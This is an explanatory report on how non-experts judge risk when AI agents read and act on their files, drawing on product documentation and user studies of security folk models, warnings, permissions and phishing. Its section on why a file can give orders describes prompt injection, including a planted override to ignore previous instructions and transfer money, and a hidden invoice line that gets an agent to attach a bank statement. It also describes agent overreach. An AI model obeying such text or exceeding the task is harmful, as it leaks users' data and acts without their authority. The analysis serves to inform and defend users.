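# How Non-Experts Judge Risk When AI Agents Handle Their Files

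## What changes when an AI agent reads files for someone?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as reading or renaming a file, sending a message or running a program. A chatbot without tools works only with what a person types or uploads. During 2026 several companies put agents on ordinary personal computers, and people began giving them chores such as clearing out a folder or answering email. Some of these people are lay users, meaning they do not work in software or computer security.

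Lay users, like everyone else, rely on mental models, which are working ideas of how something functions that people use to predict what it will do. For example, someone who believes that an attachment does harm only when a person double-clicks it will feel safe as long as strange attachments stay closed. Such beliefs, including the folk models of viruses and hackers that many lay users share, developed when people opened their own files, but an AI agent opens files for them.

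Anthropic released its agent for office and household work, Claude Cowork, in January 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reported that users give it access to a specific folder, and that it can tidy a messy downloads folder by renaming the files according to their content. At first only subscribers on plans of $100 or $200 a month could have it; by late 2026 Anthropic offered it on every paid plan. OpenAI followed on 9 July with ChatGPT Work, announced in OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Its desktop version can use a person's local files and apps, and it comes with every plan, including the free one. OpenAI also reported that more than a million people were using Codex, the coding agent whose technology went into ChatGPT Work, for work outside software development. (That is not a count of lay users, since programmers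 have receipts to sort too.)

Microsoft started earlier but has moved more slowly. In November 2025 it began a preview for Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test early versions of Windows. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) described the preview as letting its Copilot assistant perform tasks directly on local files. A year later, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft demonstrated a Copilot feature that searches, renames and moves files on the user's computer. Nová's *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory* (2026) reported a plan to bring local file access to Copilot+ certified PCs within months. Microsoft also now supports OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Windows with a companion app.

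### The loop and what it can reach

A language model takes in text and outputs text, so it cannot read or change a file directly. The rest of the agent is ordinary software, which sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model may then output a tool call, a short structured request that names one tool and its inputs, for example to list a folder or open a document. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and sends it all back to the model, which outputs either another call or a final answer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) similarly defines agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and execute external tools.

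Older systems relied more on workflows specified by a developer. In newer ones, the language model drives the next action, as *Agents on the Desktop* puts it, and nobody writes the order of the steps in advance. The contents of one file can therefore affect what the agent does next.

A single request can lead an agent to take dozens of actions. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) asked Cowork to look through three months of blog drafts and suggest which were nearly ready to publish. Cowork first ran a one-line search command, which found 46 files. It then ran 44 separate web searches to check which drafts had already appeared on the site, and gave a short list of suggestions. The search command was visible on screen, and Willison, a programmer, inferred from its odd folder path that Cowork was working in a sealed-off environment containing only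 the folder it had been given. A lay user would probably not infer that from the same line.

An agent's access scope is the set of folders, accounts and tools that it can reach. Folders are the easiest of these to picture, but access to a folder means more than reading its files. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a page for staff and students, warns that the agent can read, write, create and permanently delete files in a folder the user has given it access to. In the mode that OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") recommends for most tasks, ChatGPT's desktop app can edit files within its current workspace and asks before going beyond it or using the internet.

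A connector links the agent to an account on another service, such as Gmail or Google Drive. TechWolf's *Wiring up connectors*, a company training course, compares it to a permission slip and notes that once a connector is on, every task can use it, whether or not the user mentions it. According to OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*, a user who connects SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service for workplaces, can ask about any files that the connected account can access. In a large organisation, that may include many files the user has never opened.

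A skill is a file of instructions, often downloaded, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. Every's *Vibe Check Claude Cowork Is Claude Code for the Rest of Us* gives the example of following a company's style guide. A skill on its own doesn't give the agent access to new folders or accounts, but it affects what the agent does with those it can already access. Anthropic also distributes plugins, which bundle skills with connectors, so a person who installs what looks like a set of instructions may also be widening the agent's access scope.

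A permission prompt is a dialog that asks the user to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. A setting controls how often these prompts appear. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists three modes. In Manual, the agent pauses for approval. In Auto, an automated check reviews most actions in the user's place, and the agent asks far less often. In Skip, almost nothing stops the agent from acting. Anthropic is making Auto the default on its individual and Team plans, while Enterprise plans generally start in Manual. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always allow" option that, for eligible personal accounts, ends repeated prompts for the actions it covers.

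Some permission prompts authorize many actions at once. In Microsoft's Ignite demonstration, as reported in TecStudio's *Copilot do Windows 11 vai organizar arquivos locais após autorização do usuário* (2026), Copilot asked to read and change files and offered two choices, "Not now" and "Allow for this session". The second covers the whole conversation. Copilot then searched the Downloads folder for analyst reports, created a folder in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, and moved eight PDFs into it. None of the file names identified the PDFs as analyst reports, so Copilot had to read the documents to find them.

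### Sorting a Downloads folder and answering an invoice

One of Anthropic's sample requests is "Organize my Downloads folder by type and date". Suppose a woman wants Cowork to do this and to reply to a roofer whose invoice is somewhere in the folder. She uses Auto mode, and she connected her email weeks ago for another purpose. These details follow Anthropic's documentation as of late 2026; other products differ.

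1. She connects the Downloads folder and types her request. The model has read only the request. The authority is hers, and she can see what she is granting, at least by name.
2. The model outputs a call to list the folder, and reads the file names that come back. Her grant of the folder covers this. She sees a progress indicator.
3. Names like "scan_0041.pdf" settle nothing, so the agent opens the files. The model now reads the invoice, a bank statement and a letter from a clinic. This happens on Anthropic's servers, still under the folder grant. She reads none of it, and sees at most some file names going by.
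4. The agent creates subfolders and moves the files into them. The grant covers writing as well as reading, so she may see no new dialog. If the agent were about to delete something permanently, she would get a permission prompt and would have to select "Allow".
5. To find the roofer's original message, the agent searches her mail through the connector. The model reads that message and whatever else the search returns. The authority is now that of her mail account. Unless the automated check flags something, she sees only another progress indicator.
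6. The agent writes a reply and calls the tool that sends it. The message leaves from her account, and the roofer will take it as hers. If the sending tool is on the setting "Needs approval", Auto mode sends the reply without asking her, again unless the check flags it. Manual mode would show her a prompt here. So would Auto, if she had set this one tool to "Always ask".
7. The agent reports that it has sorted the folder and answered the invoice. She reads the report, which comes from the same model that read the files.

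From the second step on, the model does the reading, and the woman sees progress indicators and a summary. She keeps both the authority and the responsibility throughout. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that users remain responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf, including messages sent and data modified. If she had read the invoice and replied herself, she would have had a chance to notice anything odd about it before replying.

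In the preview Microsoft described in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent ran under its own account on the PC, which distinguished its work from the user's. It could still reach folders such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures. A separate account helps people work out afterwards who did what, but the user still hasn't read the file.

### Why a file can give orders

When a PDF viewer opens an invoice containing the sentence "send me your bank statement", it only displays the sentence. A language model receives instructions and file contents together in one long sequence of text. By the fifth step of the example, that sequence holds the provider's standing instructions, the woman's request, the list of files, the text of the invoice, the clinic's letter and several emails. The software can label the parts, and developers train models to follow the user and treat file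 contents as material to work on. But the labels are also text in the same sequence, and the training makes this behavior more likely without guaranteeing it. Michael and Roesner write that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data".

An agent cannot simply ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because useful files often contain instructions it needs to follow. An invoice may ask the customer to quote reference number 118 when replying, and an agent that left the number out would be doing the job badly. But the invoice could also say "Please attach your latest bank statement when replying", with the same grammar and in the same place on the page. The model has to judge each time which requests the user would want it to follow.

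Prompt injection exploits this. It is text placed in a file, message or web page that an agent mistakes for an instruction. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to summarise some emails, and one of them contains text telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and transfer $1,000. In the Downloads folder, it could be a line in the roofer's invoice, perhaps in white letters on a white background, so that even someone who opened the PDF would see an ordinary bill.

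Anthropic gives two conditions for a successful attack. The agent must be able to read content from outside the user's "trust boundary", the set of sources the user considers safe and under control, and it must be able to take actions that could harm the user. If either condition fails, an attack becomes harder. Both hold in the example. Without the mail connector, a planted line might still get the agent to scramble the folder, but the attacker would lose the most obvious way to get the bank statement out.

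The boundary is less clear than it sounds. Anthropic gives "your personal files" as an example of what lies inside it, but most of what is in a Downloads folder was written by somebody else, even though a person would naturally count that folder among her personal files. Anthropic trains its models to refuse malicious instructions and scans incoming content for them, but it still tells users that the chance of an attack is not zero.

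### Mistake, overreach and an outsider's text

Suppose the reply to the roofer does go out with the bank statement attached. This could have happened in three ways, and her Sent folder would look the same in each. The agent may have confused two scans and attached the wrong one. That is a mistake, because it was trying to do what she asked and did it badly. It may instead have attached the statement on purpose, to reassure the roofer that she can pay. That is overreach, meaning an action or data access that goes beyond what the user's task called for. Or an outsider may have planted text in the invoice that led the agent to attach the statement.

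The causes matter because they work in different ways. In Willison's run, Cowork made a small mistake when it recommended a draft that was actually a set of upgrade instructions, already published elsewhere and never meant for the blog. This did no harm because Willison had only asked for suggestions. A mistaken move can often be reversed, and Microsoft's demonstration ended with an undo button, but an undo button can't recall an email. An agent with wide access has more opportunities to overreach because it can reach more than the task needs. An outsider's text differs from both mistakes and overreach because the person who wrote it can choose what to ask for and reword a line that fails.

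Researchers do not always distinguish between these threats. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions. Six had no stated threat, and most of the others guarded against a non-malicious agent that goes wrong because of prompt injection, its own errors, or both. This is reasonable enough for an engineer, since a rule that stops bank statements from leaving the computer works whatever the cause. It is less helpful to a person who has to notice a problem as it happens.

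In its safety guidance, Anthropic accepts that users cannot check every command and tells them to watch for unexpected patterns, such as the agent opening files they did not mention or a task growing beyond what they asked for. The launch version also told them to monitor for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection, and Willison objected that it was unfair to ask this of people who are not programmers. His objection seems right, and it also applies to the milder advice about unexpected patterns. In the third step above, the agent opens files that nobody mentioned, and everything is going well. To recognize an unexpected pattern, a person needs some idea of what the agent normally does, and lay users have had very little time to form one.

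## How do lay users judge what is dangerous on a computer?

Lay users have had decades to form ideas about viruses and hackers. In 2010 the researcher Rick Wash published a study of those ideas based on interviews with 33 home computer users in the United States. He chose people who differed widely from one another and had no training in computer security, as Thompson and McGill explain in *Mining the Mind* (2017), and he refined his questions over several rounds. Such interviews can show which beliefs exist but not how common each one is.

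### Eight folk models and the advice that fits them

Wash described eight folk models, four about viruses (a word many people use for any malicious program) and four about hackers. *A Comparison of American and German Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Kauer, Günther and colleagues, 2012) repeated his study in Germany. The researchers interviewed 17 people in a first round and 9 in a second, and found all eight models again. They asked about precautions as well as beliefs, so their results also show which security advice goes with which model. The table lists Wash's models, with what the German interviewees believed and did.

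| Folk model | What people believe | What they do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses are bad | A virus is harmful in some vague way, and a person has to download or run it to catch it | Avoid dubious websites, links and attachments, and run antivirus software for comfort. They worry little, because they trust their own behaviour |
| Viruses are buggy software | A virus slows or crashes the computer and has no purpose beyond annoyance. The person still has to click on something | Watch which files they trust. One man went on downloading cracked games, because he thought the viruses in them were milder than normal ones |
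| Viruses cause mischief | Somebody wrote the virus to produce pop-ups or destroy data, and visiting a suspect site can be enough to catch it | Use security software without relying on it completely, since it cannot know every virus |
| Viruses support crime | Criminals use viruses to steal identities, passwords and money | Worry about their personal data, but go on banking online |
| Hackers are graffiti artists | Gifted young people break in for fun or to impress others, and pick victims by accident or from among people they know | Mostly do not know how to protect themselves, because they do not know how a break-in works |
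| Hackers are burglars | Criminals break in to steal bank details and other personal information, and anybody could be a victim | Doubt that their own computer holds anything valuable. About half would not know what to do in an attack beyond disconnecting or shutting down |
| Hackers are criminals who hunt big targets | Organised professionals go after companies and rich people | Do not try to protect themselves from these hackers, because they do not see themselves as worthwhile targets |
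| Hackers are contractors | Specialists steal customer records from large companies and sell them to other criminals | Take care over what they give to websites, and use a different password for each one |

The behaviour in each row is fairly sensible if the belief is true. Someone who thinks that a virus needs a person's help to get in will rely almost entirely on being careful about what she opens, and treat antivirus software as an extra. Someone who thinks that hackers want company secrets has no reason to secure a laptop full of holiday photos. People who held the contractor model had the best password habits in the table, even though most of them did not think hackers were after them directly. They expected a thief to find their details in a shop's database, and took precautions that suit that danger.

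The eight models barely account for attackers who want a computer regardless of who owns it. A botnet, for example, is a network of hijacked home computers that criminals use for jobs such as sending spam, and even a computer with nothing valuable on it is useful for this. One German interviewee mentioned botnets. Kauer and colleagues recommend telling everyone else about them, especially people who feel safe because they think attackers choose victims for their wealth or importance.

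The German interviews also produced three models that Wash had not reported. Some people believed that governments make viruses, some that governments employ hackers, and some that hackers pursue causes of their own, as the group Anonymous does. The German press had recently covered the "Staatstrojaner", a police surveillance program, and one interviewee brought it up. These beliefs may be specific to Germany or simply newer. Kauer and colleagues mention both explanations, but their data can't separate them. Unlike in Wash's study, everyone with the vague "viruses are bad" model ran antivirus software. The sample was small and about three quarters male, and it deliberately included people with different levels of security knowledge, two of whom had looked at their router's logs. Still, finding the same eight models in another country and language is decent evidence that Wash's results were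 not peculiar to the 33 Americans he interviewed.

### How common these beliefs are

Thompson and McGill turned Wash's models into a questionnaire and had 609 adults in the United States rank the possible answers to each question. Most people connected viruses with theft. 67% ranked gathering information first among a virus's purposes, and 69% ranked stolen information first among its effects, compared with 15% for annoying problems. When asked about hackers, 54% said that anyone can be a target and 35% said that hackers choose by opportunity. At most 11% therefore put first the big-target view, the model associated with doing nothing. But people who say that anyone can be a target may still not feel at risk themselves. The Germans who thought of hackers as burglars also agreed that anyone could be a victim, but they thought it was very unlikely to be them.

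People disagreed much more about how a virus gets into a computer. Thirty-nine percent put running a file first, and 32% thought infection happens automatically. The belief that a file is harmless until somebody opens it is therefore common but far from universal.

Thompson and McGill also tested whether the same people tend to hold certain beliefs together, using a technique that shops use to learn which products customers buy together. They found no useful patterns, only ones that led back to the most popular answers, which most respondents had given anyway. Respondents also mixed Wash's models freely. Two thirds thought that viruses exist to gather information, but 49% named mischief-makers as the most likely creators of viruses and only 34% named criminals. In Germany, every interviewee held more than one model. The eight models are therefore probably better understood as ideas that people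 draw on depending on the situation than as eight types of person.

Wash and Rader (2015), in *Too Much Knowledge?*, had earlier surveyed 1,993 Americans about simpler beliefs, such as whether viruses create visible problems and whether hackers target home users. Many people held their beliefs only weakly, and they were the least likely to say they take protective action. This is a correlation between self-reports, but it is some evidence that a false belief about security is not always worse than a vague one. Someone who wrongly believes that every virus causes pop-ups may still run a scanner, while someone without a clear view has no particular reason to.

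Rader and Wash also studied where these beliefs come from. In *Identifying Patterns in Informal Sources of Security Information* (2015), they used software to sort security information by topic. Peers mostly talk about who carries out attacks, while experts explain how attacks work and the news covers the consequences. This fits the German interviews fairly well. All of the participants had some picture of a hacker, such as someone with long hair or someone living in Russia, but most had no idea how a hacker gets into a computer.

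### Files and found USB drives

Folk models are general, but users have to decide about particular files, sometimes after seeing a warning. In *Don't work. Can't work?*, Krol, Moroz and Sasse (2012) asked 120 people to bring their own laptops and try out a tool that summarised academic articles. One of the articles triggered a warning about downloading a PDF. Every participant noticed the warning, but 98 (81.7%) downloaded the file anyway.

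Krol and colleagues blamed this on frequent exposure to warnings and the high number of false alarms, which seems a better explanation than carelessness. Even an attentive person learns little from a warning that repeatedly appears before harmless files. The setting matters too, because researchers had given the participants the tool and the task, and a person might reasonably assume that researchers would not hand out an infected article. People will evidently override a warning about a PDF when everything else seems trustworthy. The figure probably overstates how many would do so with a PDF from a stranger.

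In another experiment, there was no warning and nobody to vouch for the files. For *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues scattered 297 USB drives around a large University of Illinois campus in April 2015. Plugging in a found drive is a serious risk even if the finder opens no files, because an attacker can reprogram it to act as a keyboard and enter malicious commands, as researchers had shown the year before. The drives in the experiment were harmless. They held web pages disguised as ordinary documents, and each page loaded an image from the team's server, so the team knew when somebody had opened it.

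People took 290 of the drives and opened files on 135 of them, or 45%. The first connection came within six minutes. Tischer and colleagues put the attack's success rate between 45% and 98%, because a person could plug in a drive without opening any files. The upper figure assumes that everyone who took a drive plugged it in, so the lower one is safer to use. In an earlier, smaller test, from a master's thesis they cite, the figure was 22 of 60 drives.

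The researchers used five versions of the drive to see whether appearance made a difference. Finders opened files on 53% of the drives with keys attached, 50% of those labelled "confidential", 50% of those labelled as exam solutions and 45% of those with no label. Only a return address seemed to discourage people. Finders opened files on 29% of those drives, probably because they already had an address and didn't need to look inside, though the difference from the unlabelled drives could be chance (p = 0.10). When asked why they had connected a drive, 68% of people said they wanted to find the owner and 18% said they were curious. Three of the five versions held a file labelled as the owner's résumé, which would be the obvious place to look for a phone number, but nearly half of the people with those drives opened the winter holiday photos first.

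The people who found the drive examined it for signs of who had lost it. Few seem to have asked whether somebody had left it there on purpose. Of those who answered the survey, 68% had taken no precautions. Ten people had scanned the drive with antivirus software, and five had trusted their computer to protect them, one of them because it was a MacBook. Another five had used a university computer or one of their own that they were willing to lose. The respondents were students and staff, and their scores on a standard questionnaire about security habits did not differ significantly from those of other people at the university. They were more averse to risk than the general population, except in their hobbies.

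Researchers know less about how people read a file's name or type. In *Insights into User Behavior in Dealing with Internet Attacks*, Onarlioglu, Yilmaz and colleagues tested 164 people online with up to 44 safe and dangerous scenarios, and found that many took a file's size as a sign of danger. Size is a poor guide, since malicious programs and home videos can both be any size. In the same tests, trick banners on file-sharing sites fooled people at a high rate.

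The extension is the part of a file name that does matter, because the computer uses these letters after the last dot to decide what to do with the file. A file ending in ".docx" opens in a word processor, and one ending in ".exe" runs as a program. Kaspersky's *To open or not to open* warns of files ending in ".docx.exe", which are programs posing as documents. Windows normally hides the last extension, so a person may see only a name ending in ".docx". She can also see an icon, but the program's maker chose it.

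### Links and the padlock

Web addresses are harder to read than file names because the important part is in the middle. A site's owner registers a name, such as paypal.com, which appears just before the first single slash, and can put anything to the left of it. One link in the tests by Onarlioglu and colleagues had "paypal" near the front but belonged to a site called hostding. Another had Twitter's name before an @ sign and led to a site whose name was one letter short. A person who reads from left to right and stops at the first name she recognises will misjudge both links.

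Many participants instead judged addresses by length and treated long ones as dangerous. Some attacks do hide a script or a code at the end of a link, but ordinary websites also produce very long addresses, and the tests included a harmless one. Judging by length can also make dangerous links seem safe, because link-shortening services replace the real address with a brief one that gives no clue to the destination. Shortened links often deceived participants without technical backgrounds, who were largely unaware of tools for expanding a link before clicking on it.

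Many of the non-technical participants did about as well as the security experts on simple, familiar threats such as email scams, though they relied on intuition and did not grasp how serious the threats were. They did worse than the experts on more sophisticated attacks. Onarlioglu and colleagues recruited volunteers by offering them a chance to test their security knowledge, and the participants knew throughout that they were being tested. Both should have made them more careful than usual, so they probably do worse in daily life.

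Research of this kind goes back at least to 2006, when Dhamija and colleagues tested 22 people to learn which phishing tricks work and why. Other researchers have studied the browser's own signals, such as the padlock and the letters "https" at the start of an address. These signals mean that the connection is encrypted, so an eavesdropper on the network can't read what passes between the browser and the site. They don't show that the site is honest, because a scammer can also encrypt the connection to a fake bank and still receive any password the customer enters.

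Most people do not seem to know what the signal means, let alone what it leaves out. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey reported by Security Magazine, 33% of American internet users knew that the "s" in "https" means that traffic is encrypted. Onarlioglu and colleagues cite earlier interviews by Friedman and colleagues, in which many people could not reliably tell from browser screenshots whether a connection was secure.

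### Apps and permissions

*If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (2017) examined how people choose among apps that need permission to access their cloud storage, a decision much like turning on a connector for an agent. People could protect their privacy by picking an app from a company that already had access, so that fewer companies would hold their data. Most did not consider this and picked the app with the more professional logo, the fuller description, the better name or the more trustworthy address. Twelve people said they had stuck with a company they had dealt with before. Two people meant to do the same but misremembered which company it was.

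For *I Just Press Allow* (2026), Popuri, Sanghi and colleagues interviewed 50 people in and around Indian cities who had only recently come online, through a smartphone. Their education ranged from no schooling to postgraduate degrees. One participant, a construction worker, had tried to book a cab with an app that requested access to her location, contacts and microphone. When she refused, the app would not open. After several attempts she allowed everything, and she has done so with every app since. Popuri and colleagues call this resigned consent, meaning that people agree because they see no alternative. Most participants did not read permission prompts or privacy policies. The texts were long, technical and often in English, which many participants did not read well.

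These users based their judgements on people. A house helper passed her phone to her son whenever a permission request appeared. Another asked her nephew whether a video-calling app was safe, and he told her that everyone uses it. A tailor who wanted a loan let a shopkeeper install a loan app, saw requests for access to her camera and text messages, and accepted his word that this was normal. A shopkeeper may have his own reasons for wanting the installation to go smoothly, which a son presumably does not.

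Another tailor in the study had installed a torch app and later noticed that it had access to her call logs and her camera. She thought this made no sense, and she was right, because a mismatch between what an app is for and what it can reach is about the best evidence of trouble on a permission screen. But she took it as proof that she did not understand how these things work, and she stopped checking permissions altogether. Generalising from these interviews to everybody with a phone would be rash, because Popuri and colleagues recruited only people who did not know what happens in the background.

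More experienced users also seem to decide early. *From Discovery to Decisions* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 Android users in the United States and follows them from first needing an app, through finding and installing it, to first use. In all four typical journeys it describes, how people respond to a permission request depends on cues they met much earlier, such as where they heard of the app, what type of app it is and whether people they trust use it. By the time the request appears, they have usually made up their minds about the app, and the request matters little.

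### How experts and lay users spot a suspicious email

For *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Wash (2020) interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes. The experts first took each email at face value, tried to make sense of it given what else was happening in their lives, and noticed small things that were off. Then a particular feature, usually a link that asked them to act, made them suspect phishing. They looked for technical evidence only after that, and once they found some, they deleted or reported the email.

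Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021), in *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, based a survey on this account. They recruited 297 Americans without technical expertise, roughly matched to the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and asked each about one suspicious email they remembered. Their process began much as the experts' had. When asked what stood out, 76% named the request for an action, 52% the topic, 44% links and 41% mistakes or poor quality. The email was unexpected in 95% of cases. One respondent immediately recognized a bill as fake because the company it claimed to come from was a customer that paid them, and they never paid it. Another noticed that the Social Security Administration was called a "bureau" in the email.

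The two groups differ more in what they do once they are suspicious. Among the lay respondents, 73% took at least one step to investigate, most often looking more closely at the sender's address (36%). Only 12% checked where a link led, 7% by hovering over it, which is safe, and 5% by clicking on it, which is what the attacker wanted. Some asked somebody else for an opinion (18%), and a few contacted the supposed sender by phone or in person.

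Wash reported more checking in Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021), where he wrote that most of the non-experts he had talked to either contacted the sender or asked others for help. But he was describing people who had already thought of phishing, and people mention such checks more readily in conversation than on a checklist. The survey's lower figures are a better guide to how often people do either. The survey does support his other point, that noticing something odd is easier than remembering that phishing could explain it, as real emails are often odd too. Nthala and Wash, in *How Non-Experts Try to Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, found that lay users come to consider phishing in four different ways, each drawing on different knowledge and skills.

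None of this shows how accurate lay users are. The survey covered only emails that people had found suspicious, so it excluded every successful deception. Of the respondents, 16% said they had fallen for a phishing or other scam email at some point. They were still very confident, averaging 8.9 out of 10. One respondent called the number in a clumsy but genuine fraud alert, then grew suspicious, hung up, and called the company again on a number they already knew.

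Experts also rely less on spotting threats. In a survey quoted in Schneier on Security's *Comparing the Security Practices of Experts and Non-Experts*, 231 security experts and 294 non-experts described how they protect themselves. The experts' most frequent answers included installing software updates and using two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Both measures help even when a person misjudges an email.

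### Which cues carry information

A cue helps people judge danger if it tends to look different when there is danger and an attacker cannot easily fake the safe version. Most of what people look at on a screen is weak by this standard. An attacker can copy a logo, write a full description, and choose a pleasant name and any icon. A scammer can also get a padlock for next to nothing. Address length and file size vary for too many innocent reasons, and someone who leaves a USB drive for others to find can write anything on its label. Familiarity is also a weak cue, since 72% of respondents in the survey by Wash and colleagues felt that they had received emails like the suspicious one before.

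Spelling mistakes in a text are a fair reason for suspicion, but correct spelling is only weak evidence that the text is safe, and it is weaker now that anyone can have a language model fix the mistakes.

Some technical cues are useful to people who can read them. The registered name in a web address identifies the site, and the last extension of a file name distinguishes a program from a document, but neither guarantees safety. A document can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it, and Tischer and colleagues describe a case from 2013 in which an attacker could run code while the computer was only generating a preview. It is also worth comparing an app's access with its purpose, as the tailor did with the torch app, but an app with a good reason to read someone's files can still misuse them.

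The best cues come from what a person already knows, such as whether she was expecting an invoice, whether she has dealt with this roofer, and whether the company usually asks for payment this way. An attacker generally has to guess at these things, and Wash and colleagues point out that email filters lack this information too. Many legitimate emails are unexpected, so surprise is a reason to check, not proof of fraud. The most reliable check is to contact the supposed sender using a number or address she had before the message came, because the attacker does not control it. A relative's advice is only as good as what the relative knows, and the nephew who approved the video-calling app knew that it was popular, which does not show that it was safe.

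## What do people think an agent can see and do, and what do they let it reach?

People mostly learn what a new agent does by using it, whereas they can often judge a suspicious email by what they already know about the sender. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people who had never used an agent try Operator and Manus, which can both use a web browser for someone. The participants worked in varied fields and most were probably lay users, although 25 had at least a bachelor's degree and 20 used generative AI almost every day. They each did two tasks, with 20 minutes for each, chosen from planning a holiday, making slides and budgeting $2,000 for personal or professional development.

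### What users infer from the screen

Most participants completed the tasks reasonably well and liked the agents, but they did not know what an agent would do in response to a request. Some thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Others wrote long opening prompts because they believed the first one had to be perfect. One man thought he had to supply the source material for his slides and was surprised when the agent did the research itself.

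A button labelled "Take Over" caused a more serious misunderstanding. When Operator needed Google Slides, it asked the user to take over the browser, sign in and hand control back. One participant thought she was being told to make the slides herself, and complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me". Signing in also lets the agent work inside the user's Google account, and someone who misreads the request this way isn't deciding whether to allow that access.

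Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one malfunction. Operator usually froze without an error message, and people blamed the website, their own prompts or the security settings on their computer. Their security settings were unlikely to be the cause, because Operator worked in a browser on a separate computer and the user saw only a preview of it. At least some participants seem to have pictured the agent working on their own machine.

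Manus displayed a log of everything it did, but the log was of limited help. One participant who read "scrolling down" and "clicking element" could not tell whether these were ordinary jargon or signs of a fault. Another wondered whether the agent would go faster if he turned off the display of its thinking. Like the folk models of viruses, this was a sensible guess by someone who couldn't see how the software worked.

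Experienced users can be just as unsure about where their data goes. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) began with interviews with 15 Chinese users of agents that operate websites and apps. Most were probably not lay users. Eleven had postgraduate degrees, 14 were men, and some used agents to review code. Many still had no clear idea what the agents collected or whom they shared it with. One said he would never read the documentation because he had neither the time nor the expertise to judge it.

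Some participants guessed that companies trained models on their data or stored it on cloud servers, though they had no evidence for this. Others believed that an agent could collect company files from their laptops, which Zhang and colleagues class as a mistake. That belief may have been wrong about the agents these people used, but it would be roughly right about Claude Cowork if the files were in a folder it had been given. What an agent can see varies by product, so people who are guessing can't tell whether their belief is true of the one they use.

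The interviewees worried most about screenshots and the passwords that might appear in them during a login. This fear is reasonable, but many web agents also read the code behind a page, which can contain personal information that never appears on the screen. Someone who checks the visible page before letting the agent see it may therefore miss part of what the agent receives.

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, studied expectations by having a researcher play the agent from another room, which the 20 participants learned only afterwards. Participants typed requests for a holiday rental or online shopping and watched the cursor move. The researcher sometimes deliberately chose the wrong option or pretended to get stuck. The participants worked at a large technology company and already knew something about agents, so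 they were not lay users.

Participants liked seeing the cursor, partly because they could use it to tell what the agent had looked at. One said that if it scrolled through only six rental listings, they would know it had considered only those six. That is a good inference for an agent that works by scrolling, but not for one that searches a whole folder with a single command, as Cowork did with Willison's blog drafts, because nothing on the screen moves from file to file.

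Another participant compared the agent to a personal assistant, who would know which city the user was in without being told. Someone else suggested that it could look up missing travel dates in the user's calendar. An agent needs access to a lot of personal information to help in these ways. Participants wanted it to ask before using such information and to stop before doing anything irreversible, such as making a purchase that could not be cancelled. But they agreed that they would rarely watch it closely in real life, because an agent they had to watch would save them little time, and one pointed out that a stop button doesn't help a user who isn't watching.

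Programmers have similar gaps in understanding. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, whereas almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. A half-hour interview probably exposes gaps that a multiple-choice question does not. Still, 62.6% of survey respondents had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed.

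### What people say they would share

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked a broader group about access. They recruited 205 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and dropped two for invalid answers. They report no screening for technical background, so most participants were probably lay users, though comfortable with computers.

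The participants imagined that they were training a futuristic personal assistant. In five questions, they chose the tools or data it would need for a request. In another 20, they decided whether it could share certain data with a tool, such as a travel booking service. They could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no for this occasion only. Five of these 20 questions included data that the tool did not need. All 20 warned that the assistant or its tools might collect too much data, and everyone had first answered questions about their attitude to privacy. The warnings and the privacy questions probably made people more careful than they would be at home.

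The table shows how often they gave a standing answer in each area of life.

| Area | "Always share" | "Never share" |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |
| All areas | 33.8% | 10.7% |

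Just over half of all answers applied to one occasion only. Most people were still willing to settle some decisions permanently, since 82.8% chose "always share" at least once and 68.0% chose "never share" at least once.

Areas are only a rough guide to what people allow, because people distinguished between tools within them. For work tasks, they gave the assistant standing permission to take data from a calendar in 43.8% of cases, but from a cloud drive in only 22.6%. For travel, where the drive held passport scans and visa records, the drive figure was 17.8%. Still, people were usually willing to share files from the drive if they were asked each time. Counting one-time approvals, they allowed access in 87.1% of work cases and 74.1% of travel cases.

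The kind of data also affected what participants shared. They withheld Social Security numbers in 46.3% of cases and passport information in 54.0%, often when the task required that data. They were much freer with data that sounded harmless, sharing the name of a Slack workspace, for example, in 88.9% of the cases where the tool did not need it.

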